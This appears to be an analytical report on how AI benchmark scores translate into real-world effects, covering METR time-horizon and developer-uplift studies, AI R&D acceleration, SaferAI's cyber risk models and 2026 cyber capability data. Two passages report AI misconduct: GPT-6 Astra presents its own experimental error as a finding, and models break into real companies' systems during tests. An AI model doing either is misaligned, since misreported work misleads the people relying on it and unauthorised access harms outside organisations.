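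The intervals are wide because few of the tasks in the earlier suite were long. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. Because of regression to the mean, the tasks with the longest estimates probably include many whose length METR overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

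The choice of tasks matters too. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. By June, METR (2026) had run Anthropic's new model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in human task times changed the doubling times by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, a tenfold rise in the horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally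 hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Recent forecasts of the horizon itself have been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The November figure, about a working week, was already near 40 hours, although METR had changed the tasks by then. Biology forecasters also expected AI to reach the virology score years later than it did.

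### From passing tests to usable work

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that how long a task takes people strongly predicted whether a model would pass it, but called the link to real-world impact unclear. When METR introduced the measure, it noted that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

In August 2025, METR (2025) compared automatic and human grading of the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but human reviewers judged none of it ready to use. Common problems included missing tests, poor documentation and untidy formatting. The reviewers estimated that the passing solutions needed 26 minutes of repair on average.

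Only about seven solutions passed, so even with a true acceptance rate of a quarter, it could easily have happened by chance that none were accepted. The repair time is also more informative than the acceptance rate of zero. The tasks took people a little over an hour on average, so a developer might still have saved time by starting from the model's code, even though none of it was acceptable as it stood.

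A larger METR study (Whitfill and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for three of the benchmark's projects. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites this result as evidence that benchmarks don't measure the quality of working code.

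Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers also showed them human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. The estimate that half of the passing AI fixes would fail review already allows for this inconsistency. Without the comparison, a forecaster would have blamed the AI models for some rejections that human work would also have received.

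The study didn't let the models respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would, so some of the rejected fixes might have needed only a second attempt. The models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the one-half figure describes that generation. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this trend was weaker than for the gap itself.

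Newer models still fall short on less tidy work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

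The failures often involved judgement. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

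A score of 65% therefore does not mean that a model can take over 65% of the work. If a person has to check and repair every task, the model has fully automated none of them, and a rise from 65% to 80% might change little. A rise to 100% on one task would let Epoch hand that task over. Epoch already partly automates the making of basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right first time.

Epoch also removed the chart task from the test, which makes the remaining results look worse. If evaluators drop each task once models can do it, the tasks left will always make models look unable to do the job, no matter how much of it they have taken over. A forecaster should count the removed tasks too.

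Epoch tested six models in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the staff standard, even though two of the six lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. METR's November update found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

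One likely reason is that developers can train models by trial and error on tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to check. A benchmark of such tasks may overstate progress on work that only a person can judge.

### From usable work to faster work

In METR's first randomized trial of developers, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Outside experts in economics expected a 39% cut, and those in machine learning expected 38%.

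The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. The table converts each change in time to a change in speed and adds METR's later results.

| Forecast or result | Change in time per task | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64× |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61× |
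| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32× |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25× |
| Measured in early 2025 | +19% | 0.84× |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | 1.22× |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | 1.04× |

If the base rate is 1× (no effect on speed), the machine-learning experts' forecast gives a shrinkage factor (b) of about −0.4, which is negative, as it was for the arrhythmia drugs. But this b measures how well experts predicted speed, not how well a test score did, and it comes from one trial of 16 people.

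The setting was also unfavourable to AI because these developers knew their projects in detail, and the projects had high standards for documentation and testing, which the automatic graders of the time did not check. Beginners, or people working on unfamiliar code, might have gained more. METR described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the estimates in February. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include a small slowdown, but the estimate for returning developers was far below the original estimate of a 19% increase in time.

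METR believed these figures understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who joined. Some developers also now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any single task had taken.

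This kind of selection can make the measured saving much smaller than the true one. Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time needed for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks where AI helps, the saving measured on the remainder falls to about 17%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the developer removes those tasks before METR makes the assignments.

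The problem gets worse as models improve, because more developers become unwilling to work without them. METR therefore decided to redesign the experiment. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, all participants used AI on the same task. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, which is 1.8 times as fast.

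This design removes the temptation to hold tasks back, but it measures the gain from one model to the next rather than the gain from having AI at all. The pilot also used only one task, making code run faster. A computer can time the result, and recent models are especially strong at this kind of work, so the 1.8× may not apply to the parts of a researcher's job that depend more on judgement.

Surveys are a poor substitute for these experiments. The developers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect on their own work. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to assess the risk from automated research, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk.

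### From faster work to faster research

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

The public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure was lower either because the index had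 understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it. If that estimate is right, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

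METR also measured the acceleration mainly with benchmarks, so Anthropic could be raising scores twice as fast while its models' ability to do usable work improves more slowly. In its separate assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Even so, the result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15× to 1.3× for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. On a log scale, Greenblatt's prediction is between a quarter and a half of the 1.7× speed-up from AI implied by METR's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk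 Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

Doubling the pace of progress may require a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If each normally contributes half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

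Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty. Faster progress also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, which raises the labour needed to perhaps 10 times.

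Informal reports from Anthropic staff put their speed-up at about 12 times, which Cotra notes is close. Developers judged their own speed so badly in 2025 that the agreement adds little support. The argument is more useful for estimating progress from a gain in labour. If a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress, a forecaster should keep about 0.3 of the labour gain on a log scale (ln 2 / ln 10). That discount would apply even if the labour gain were known exactly, because it comes from the shortage of computing power, not from measurement error.

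### A constant discount, a delay or a shrinking gap

Suppose a model's real horizon for usable work is always a quarter of its measured horizon. This is a constant bias on a log scale. The forecaster would divide every measured horizon by four and then apply a b of 1, since each doubling of the measured horizon still doubles the real one. While growth is steady, this constant discount is equivalent to a fixed delay. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the real horizon would reach any given length about seven months after the measured one did.

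They differ when growth speeds up. Companies may need a year to reorganise their work around a new model, however good it is. That delay makes current practice look about 3.3 times worse than the scores if horizons double every seven months, and about ten times worse if they double every 3.6 months. For the first year after such a speed-up, real-world results would rise only about half as fast as scores, on a log scale. A forecaster who fitted a line to that year's data would get a b of about 0.5 and wrongly conclude that half of the progress would never arrive.

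The developer trials allow a rough check on whether the gap is closing. Developers' speed with AI rose about 45%, from 0.84× for all 16 developers in the first trial to 1.22× for the ten who returned for the follow-up. Over the same period, the longest time horizon rose from about one hour to between 3.6 and 5.3 hours. On a log scale, this gives a slope of 0.2 to 0.3 units of speed per unit of horizon. The interval around the follow-up estimate alone widens that range to between about 0.05 and 0.5, and the change in sample adds further uncertainty. The slope equals b only for someone who expects a fivefold increase in horizon to make developers five times as fast.

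METR's pilot points to a steeper relationship. Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, and a working week is 3.3 times as long. If Fable 5's horizon was no longer than a working week, a 1.8-fold gain in speed implies a slope of at least 0.5. The higher slope could mean that the gap is shrinking as models improve, but it could equally mean that the pilot's task resembles METR's tests more closely than most developers' work does.

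If the gap is shrinking, outcomes are rising faster than scores, and b for the change from one model to the next is above 1. A discount measured on early-2025 models would then produce forecasts that fall further below the truth with each new generation. Developers' move from a slowdown to a probable speed-up and the forecasts of Anthropic's acceleration that were too low both fit this pattern. The slower rise in maintainers' acceptance and the leading models' continued failure on Epoch's tasks are evidence against it.

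The gap may also close abruptly, one task at a time. Better scores at making charts saved Epoch's staff little checking until Fable 5.1 could reliably make an acceptable one, at which point they handed over much of the work. A single b fitted across both periods would describe neither, so a forecaster does better to estimate which tasks are close to the point where people stop checking the results.

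## A cyber risk model: from benchmark score to expected damage

Each of the coding studies measured one step between a test score and its consequences. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to cover every step for cyber attacks in one calculation, from a hacking benchmark to dollars of damage per year. The calculation is mostly expert judgement, but it lists each judgement separately, so readers can change the ones they doubt.

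The researchers choose an attack scenario, meaning a type of attacker, target and method, and break it into factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modelers break an attack's chance of success down by step and estimate what every number would be without AI. Then they rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

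### The pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried this on one step of one attack. In the scenario, criminals send targeted phishing emails to a large American company, install malware, and then steal data or money or demand a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the criminals would successfully develop and deploy the malware once the emails had worked. Professional forecasters had earlier put this chance at 25% for criminals without AI.

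The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in which the solver must find hidden text by breaking into or analysing a practice system. A puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle the criminals' AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, give an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise their estimate.

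Seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misread what was being asked. That left five complete sets of answers, plus early answers from two people who dropped out halfway through. The averages below come from the published individual estimates.

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle solved | All experts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
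| 7 minutes | 28% | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 36% | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 35% | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 48% | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 58% | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30–35% chance of success with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles leave out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

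Both groups saw the same puzzles, so they disagreed about the puzzles' predictive validity, not about what the model could do. For the hardest puzzle, group A's estimate implies an uplift of 2.9× and group B's implies 1.5×. If group B was right, a forecaster starting from group A's figure should have multiplied the logarithm of that uplift by about 0.4.

There were only five experts, and they did not answer independently. On the last puzzle, the three people in group A all gave estimates between 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both gave 38%. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

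### From one step to nine scenarios

In December 2025 the group published full risk models for nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best cyber unit, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of electricity networks.

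Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. They worked on a single scenario, in which ten-person criminal groups use ransomware against businesses with 75 to 250 employees. Even this scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. The researchers also simulated experts for all nine scenarios by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional profiles and asking it the same kind of questions. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

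In the ransomware scenario without AI, 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, so the expected damage is about $102 million a year. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, which range from 50% to 90%. Some inputs are rough. Three ways of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers settled on 200.

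The researchers compared these figures with real losses. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as the people in the scenario, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with a recorded total of $813 million in 2024. The figures fit attack rates less well. They imply about 13 successful attacks per group each year, while the researchers' own sources suggest three or four per person, or 30 to 40 for a group of ten.

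The next table shows the main factors that the simulated experts re-estimated. The figures with AI are the most frequent values in the simulation.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI models of 2025 | With AI that solves nearly all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
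| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost per victim | $0.65m | $0.70m | $0.76m |

No factor rises by more than 22% with the AI models of 2025. But the risk model multiplies the factors, so these increases more than double the expected recovery costs, and the increases in the last column raise them about fivefold.

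For each factor, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The researchers fit a curve to each set of answers. To carry the uncertainty through the calculation, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values together, repeating this 100,000 times. Each run uses a single expert because someone who overrates AI at one step may well overrate it at the others.

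The resulting ranges are very wide. With the AI models of 2025, the simulated experts' 90% range for yearly damage in the ransomware scenario runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves nearly all the benchmark tasks, it runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

AI at its 2025 level raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. It lowered expected damage in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues trace part of these unexpected decreases to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. The narrower ranges left out some of the very high values that pull an average up.

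The simulated experts also differed from the human experts in the scenario that both groups estimated. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step were close, within 6% on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total damage could differ more than tenfold. If the human experts were closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

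Quantities can cause such large differences because, unlike probabilities, they have no upper limit. Without AI, the chance of completing all five steps in the table is about 11%, so even perfect AI help could raise it only about ninefold. The number of attackers could grow by much more, but the human experts disagreed about whether it would. Some argued that the main barrier is gaining entry to an established ransomware operation, one of which asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone using old, freely available ransomware code.

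### How errors multiply along the chain

A simplified version of the pilot's scenario shows what shrinkage does to such a forecast. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, the malware step succeeds 25% of the time, the other steps together succeed 20% of the time, and each success costs $2 million. Expected damage is then:

1,000 × 0.25 × 0.20 × $2 million = $100 million a year

Now suppose the criminals have an AI model that can solve the hardest of the five puzzles, and that it affects only the malware step. The last two columns show the uplift after shrinking it toward 1× with a shrinkage factor (b) of 0.25. That figure comes from the laboratory comparison in biology and is only illustrative, since nobody has measured b for malware.

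| Source of estimate | Chance at the malware step | Yearly damage | Chance after shrinking | Yearly damage after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 72% | $287m | 33% | $130m |
| All experts | 58% | $233m | 31% | $124m |
| Group B | 38% | $152m | 28% | $111m |

Shrinking reduces the gap between the two groups from $135 million to $19 million, but the reduction comes only from the chosen b, not from new evidence about who was right. It also discounts group B's answer twice, because those experts had already allowed for the difference between puzzles and real attacks.

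Errors multiply when experts overestimate several factors. Suppose AI really raises each of the four numbers in the example by 20%, but the experts expect 50%. Each estimated number is then 25% too high, but the forecast is $506 million when the true figure is $207 million, which makes it 2.4 times the true figure (1.25^4). The forecast of the extra damage caused by AI is 3.8 times the true figure. Splitting the attack into more steps creates more opportunities for error. With nine steps, each overestimated by 10%, the result is also 2.4 times the true figure.

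This assumes that all the errors go in the same direction. If they were independent, and as likely to be too low as too high, many would cancel out. Four independent errors of about 25% would typically make the result wrong by a factor of about 1.6. Here the errors probably do go in the same direction, because the same experts judge every step from the same benchmarks.

A forecaster can shrink the uplift of each factor or of the total. Both give the same answer if the forecaster uses the same b on a log scale. In the example, the experts' total uplift of 5.1× becomes 1.5×, and the forecast falls to $150 million. Shrinking each factor and then the total would lower the forecast to $111 million, well below the true figure. Shrinking the factors separately is worthwhile when the evidence is better for some than for others. A coding benchmark might justify a fairly high b for writing malware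 and a b near zero for negotiating a ransom.

### Judgement in place of data

The case for the method is that its numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If recorded losses then stay flat, researchers know to look for a mistake, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. Other researchers can also replace a single estimate when better evidence appears, without changing the rest. In one trial of the review process, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch poor estimates of ordinary cyber crime, but the trial did not test whether they can judge the effect of AI, with which there is much less experience.

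The weakest part is the link between benchmark tasks and attacks. The researchers found no suitable test of persuasion, so they tied the chance that a victim pays a ransom to Cybench, partly because its puzzles on codes and ciphers might indicate how well a model could encrypt files. Ranking tasks by difficulty causes another problem. On the second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, the best AI model with published results had found five of the 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st counting from the easiest. To fit these results into the risk model, the researchers assumed the AI model could find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder, although it had found only two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

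Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* In 79% of them, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. SaferAI's approach accounts for severity by estimating the damage from each attack and how often attacks occur. But Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a benchmark's measure of harmful behaviour need not halve the harm. Asking experts to estimate how the two are related does not show that their estimates are right.

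The forecasts could be too high because the risk models leave out new defences and assume that criminals can get past an AI developer's safeguards. They could also be too low. Like the share-of-risk formula, the method can't handle a kind of attack that has never happened, and it tends to understate rare, extremely costly attacks. The BountyBench results were also already out of date when the researchers used them, so the 2025 column probably understates what the best AI models could do that year.

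Neither the pilot nor the later report compares its estimates of AI's effect with subsequent incidents. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative, not a forecast, and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Checking the estimates would also be difficult because almost any plausible yearly loss would fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion. Losses also vary a great deal for other reasons. One analysis the researchers cite found that ransom payments fell by 36% in a single year. It would be easier to test one step at a time, for example by measuring uplift in getting malware to run in a practice network. The pilot's researchers recommend uplift studies, which would replace expert guesses with measurements.

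## Cyber attacks in 2026: capability on real systems and the count of victims

Events in 2026 allow a rough check of the steps SaferAI modelled between hacking scores and victims. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous that it launched Project Glasswing, a programme worth more than $100 million. In the programme, selected partners used the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

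Forecasts made that spring differed widely. In March, before the announcement, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported warnings from senior security figures of a "perfect storm" for attackers. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* described views ranging from hundreds of billions of dollars in potential damage to the opinion that small, freely available models could do similar things with the right setup. The AI researcher Yann LeCun held a view close to the second and called the reaction "drama", according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. But if such models can do the same work, attackers don't need Mythos, so LeCun's argument is not a reason to expect fewer attacks.

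### What hacking tests leave out

To break in through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Most public hacking benchmarks mainly test exploit writing, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out. Some consist of puzzles, such as Cybench, the benchmark SaferAI used. Others use flaws from real programs, such as ExploitGym, which has 898 of them. The most realistic tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must find and carry out a whole chain of steps by itself.

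Even tests that use real flaws make the work easier than it would be in practice. ExploitGym gives the model a description of each flaw and switches off standard security protections. ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in a web browser component, leaves the protections on, but its designers chose flaws that they knew or strongly suspected would let an attacker run code of their choice. A real attacker often doesn't know whether the target has a usable flaw. The simulated networks are also simpler than real ones. The UK AI Security Institute, as quoted in a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, cautions that its simulated networks have fewer machines, services and files than typical company networks, so a model has less noise to deal with.

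The tests also largely leave out defenders. None of the scoring rules that Epoch AI describes deducts points for triggering an alarm, so an attack that a company's security staff would have stopped can count as a complete success. OpenAI counts one of its simulated networks as solved if the model succeeds in any of 16 attempts, so a model with a 10% chance on each attempt would pass about 81% of the time. Real attackers can also try many times, but each failure against the same company gives its defenders a warning.

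Some limits of the tests can also make them understate real-world risk. The institute's range results in Epoch AI's comparison come from runs with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and a well-funded attacker could pay for more. Attackers can also pick the easiest of thousands of targets, whereas a benchmark scores the model on every task.

### How far Mythos was ahead

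Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of hacking ability. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in scores since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

Newer, harder benchmarks showed a large gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Sceptics had pointed out that the two models matched on a range of benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the similar scores. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and several benchmarks were too nearly solved to distinguish a good model from a better one.

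The AI Security Institute found a similar jump. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though the institute said it was unclear whether this was a new trend. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

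Mythos was also the first model to clear all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. On the simulation that no other model had finished, Mythos Preview succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. On CyScenarioBench, another benchmark of complete attacks, it finished 29% of the runs, its successor Mythos 5 finished 37%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 finished 17%. A forecaster who looked only at the easier benchmarks, where Mythos scored close to the maximum, would have overestimated how often it could complete an attack from start to finish.

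The most direct evidence that these skills carry over to real systems comes from accidents. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out an attack like the one OpenAI reported. The benchmark scores were therefore a fair guide to what was possible, but a handful of accidents can't show how often a model would succeed against a randomly chosen company.

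### The jump in disclosed flaws

Finding software flaws is harder to test than exploiting them, because no public benchmark for finding flaws still separates the best models. The alternative is to look at the flaws people have found in real software. Companies and researchers list known flaws in a public catalogue as CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), most with a severity rating. Epoch AI counts the high-severity and critical CVEs from 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux project.

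The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* reported Epoch AI's first figure for June, about 1,500, as more than 3.5 times the highest month before the Mythos announcement. Organisations amend their entries after publication, and Epoch AI later raised the June figure to about 1,550 and the pre-Mythos record from roughly 440 to 490, which reduced the multiple to a little over 3. July's total was about 2,500, or five times the pre-Mythos record.

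These figures probably leave out many of the flaws that Mythos found. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, users of Mythos Preview had identified more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by 22 May, and that not all of them were public.

### How much of the jump came from searching harder

The number of flaws found depends on how hard people search as well as on how good their tools are. If companies spend five times as much on searching and find as many flaws per dollar as before, disclosures rise fivefold even if the model has not improved. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI started a similar programme for trusted partners in May, so spending on searches must have risen sharply.

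The timing also suggests that Mythos was not the only cause. In *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, Poleg finds that the rise had begun by February, two months before the announcement, and warns that such counts measure disclosure activity, not how insecure a product is. By the middle of 2026, the number of CVEs was running more than 46% above the forecast for the year by FIRST, an international association of security teams. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the excess to AI-assisted discovery and structural changes in reporting.

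The closest thing to a controlled comparison is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had audited the code heavily and had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. We would expect this if earlier models could already find most of the flaws and other companies had not used them enough. But curl is a single project, and after so much checking it may have had few flaws left for any tool to find. The security startup AISLE also reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw can be easier than finding it in a large program.

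Glasswing partners were more impressed. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Anthropic chose these companies as partners, so their praise deserves some caution. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's main advantages in this area are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Both save experts' time, so the same team can deal with more flaws.

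Researchers would have to give an old model and a new one the same budget and the same code to tell how much of the jump came from better models and how much from harder searching. The difference matters for forecasts of harm because most criminals cannot spend $100 million. If money explains most of the jump, they will gain much less than Microsoft or Google, but if the model needs only a small budget, they could gain almost as much once they get access to one like it.

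### From disclosed flaws to exploited ones

When a company finds and repairs a flaw in its own product, attackers lose an opportunity, but the update also reveals where the flaw was. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how attackers can then target organisations that have not yet installed the update. A sharp rise in the number of flaws found could therefore lead to more attacks for a time, even if defenders find all of them.

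Attackers exploit only some of the flaws that become public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they eventually exploit 1.5% of them. They would then use about 7 of the 490 severe flaws from the previous record month, 23 of June's 1,550 and 38 of July's 2,500. The number exploited would still grow fivefold, but counting all 2,500 of July's flaws as future attacks would overestimate the total by a factor of about 67.

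The true share could be higher than 1.5%, because severe flaws in popular products probably attract more attackers than the average flaw does. AI also makes exploits easier to write, and exploit writing is the skill in which Mythos improved most clearly. But the share could be lower, because defenders found many of the new flaws before any attacker did and may have repaired them in time, and because AI searches may turn up many flaws that are hard to use in practice. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, because attackers can use one flaw against thousands of organisations and another against only one.

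Recorded Future's *June 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) gives an early indication. It lists 60 high-impact security flaws for June, 49% more than in May. Twenty-three of them were in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Chance alone could barely explain a rise from about 40 to 60 in one month.

### Conflicting counts of victims

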